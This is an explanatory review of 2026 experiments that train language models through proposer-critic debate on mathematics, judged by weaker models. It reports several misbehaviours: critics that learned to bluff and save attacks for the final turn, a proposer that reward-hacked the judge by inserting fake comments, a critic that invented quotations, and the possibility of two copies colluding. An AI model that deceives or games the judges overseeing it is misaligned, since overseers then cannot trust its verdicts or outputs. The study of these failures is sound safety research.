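In both of these experiments, the researchers assigned the answers, so training couldn't teach the model to choose right ones. In two studies from 2026, a proposer instead writes its own solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The main measure is how often the proposer's solutions are right, because that is what a user would receive. Kenton and colleagues write that after training they would keep only the first solution and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the pressure improves the solutions.

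#### A critic that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained copies of Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Their main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four versions of training:

- A program rewards the proposer when its final answer matches the known one. The researchers expected this to set the upper limit.
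- The judge hears only from the proposer, as in open consultancy.
- The judge reads the solution and a critique.
- The judge reads the solution, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and a final statement from the critic.

Accuracy on new problems rose in all four versions. With the small judge, both versions with a critic did better than consultancy but worse than training on the known answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, the four versions did about equally well, because it could already classify nearly every solution correctly.

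But the judging got worse. In the longest version, after about 50 training steps, the small judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It had also learned to say in its first statement that the solution looked correct, then attack the solution in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

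The solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse, probably because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above their average. For example, if the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct attempt still scores higher on average than a wrong one. The solutions would stop improving if the critic won every time, since all eight attempts would then get the same score.

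The published curves come from one run of each version, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The evidence that the critic bluffs is stronger than the evidence that debate beats consultancy, because the bluffing is visible in the transcripts and appeared with both judges.

Wells and colleagues blame two of their rules. The critic was rewarded for getting the solution rejected, whether or not its objections were honest, and it always had the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Comparisons between untrained debaters had found no clear effect of turn order, but this critic learned to save its attack for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

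#### One model alone, or with an opponent

In experiments published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. They kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

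The same model played Alice, who wrote the solution, and Bob, who criticised it. They split the reward according to the judge's eight votes. Both could reason privately before writing. Bob's visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it without seeing a critique.

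| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice alone, with the judge's votes as reward | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Alice and Bob, with the judge's votes as reward | 74.7% | Accuracy stays about level |
| Alice alone, with the known answers as reward | 77.3% | Accuracy stays about level |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the known answers. Debate's peak was only about two points higher. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

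The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more, because on a task without an answer key, a developer can't see when it starts and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. Then:

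MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of these and 5 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 90% and an MCC of 0.73. If it later accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, its accuracy is still 79%, but its MCC is only 0.34. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising, a sign of reward hacking. With Bob present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

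The transcripts show that when Alice trained alone, she began to fool the judge by adding comments to her solutions as if the judge or Bob had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When she trained with Bob, Alice didn't start adding such comments, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

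Slower learning might explain part of debate's stability, since it could delay hacking. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers made each training update a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning would not so easily explain the higher peak.

#### What Bob learned

Kenton and colleagues tried instructing Bob either to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both instructions. Early in training he often conceded, but conceding lowered his reward, and by the end he rarely did it. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won him a majority of the votes.

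The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without it, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a limit of 150 words may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

Bob also seems better at recognizing correct solutions than at convincing the judge. In a separate experiment with a fixed Alice, he learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when his reward depended only on this, but he improved slowly when it depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

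#### When a rebuttal helped

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. They compared Alice alone, Alice with Bob, and a three-turn version in which Alice also answered Bob's critique. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst with Alice alone, and accuracy followed the same order. Training with the rebuttal under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate training under the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had made no difference.

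This is the best evidence so far that replies can matter once debaters learn to exploit the judge. In front of the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the rebuttal gave her a chance to deny it. However, the extra turn also meant that Bob no longer spoke last, so the comparison can't separate the value of a reply from the value of speaking last. Alice's rebuttals weren't models of good argument either, since she used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

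Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but sometimes revealed that she had been instructed to. Training then overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level, with or without Bob. Bob again made the judge harder to fool. Prompting is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

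#### Whether the critic has to train too

Most of debate's theory assumes that both sides improve together. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether this is necessary, using best-of-N sampling instead of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions for each of 28 programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles, and 50 critiques of every solution. In a longer version of the experiment, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then compare solutions selected to withstand ordinary critiques with solutions selected to withstand the most damaging ones.

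Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems. An ordinary critique largely fixed this, but selecting stronger critiques brought no further measurable gain. A rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, Alice did no better against a critic that never learned than alone, so they consider it essential to train Bob with her. The two results may be compatible. During training, Alice can learn one trick that gets past a fixed critic on every problem. Best-of-N sampling selects separately for each problem, so it can't reveal such a trick. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also acknowledge that their method can't detect small benefits from a better critic.

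### Why the two mathematics studies differ

In both studies, adding a critic made the solutions more accurate, at least when the judge was weaker than the debaters. The critic also learned to exploit the judge in both. The judge's verdicts got much worse in the longest version that Wells and colleagues tried, but stayed reliable for most of training in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

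| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | Proposer and critic | Proposer and critic |
| Critic gains when | The judge rejects the solution | The judge rejects the solution |
| Critic may agree | Yes, but it doesn't pay | Yes, but it doesn't pay |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the three-turn version |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
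| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | As long as the model likes |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

The first three rows are the same in both studies, so they can't explain the difference, but they help explain why both critics stopped being honest. A critic is allowed to say that a solution is correct, but if it is rewarded only when the solution is rejected, training will teach it not to.

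Among the rules, critique length is the most likely cause. When Kenton and colleagues removed their word limit, their critic also came to dominate the game. The judge's strength probably matters too, since Bob could sway their weakened judge much more easily. They also point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why those researchers restricted its private reasoning. If a critic has little room to reason, bluffing may be easier than looking for a real mistake.

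In the study by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy kept rising despite the critic's bluffing, but in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, it collapsed. Wells and colleagues trained for only about 100 steps and capped the length of critiques, so their critic may never have become strong enough to win every time. Nobody has tested this by varying the word limit and the judge separately in one experiment.

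Carro and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still call it an open challenge to stop debaters from exploiting the judge.

### Designs without a training run

No published study seems to have trained language models using recursion, cross-examination, market making or the scoring rules of prover-estimator debate. Arcadia Alignment's researchers say they are particularly interested in trying protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims.

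The training runs also don't include a critic that can win by agreeing with the proposer, which Elasky and colleagues allowed in their rules for untrained models. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs and did no better than with Alice alone, but a draw gives the critic a different incentive than a win does. A critic that wins by agreeing would have no reason to invent a flaw in a correct solution. But if the solution were wrong, the critic could also win by helping the proposer get it past the judge, and two copies of one model might learn to do that every time.
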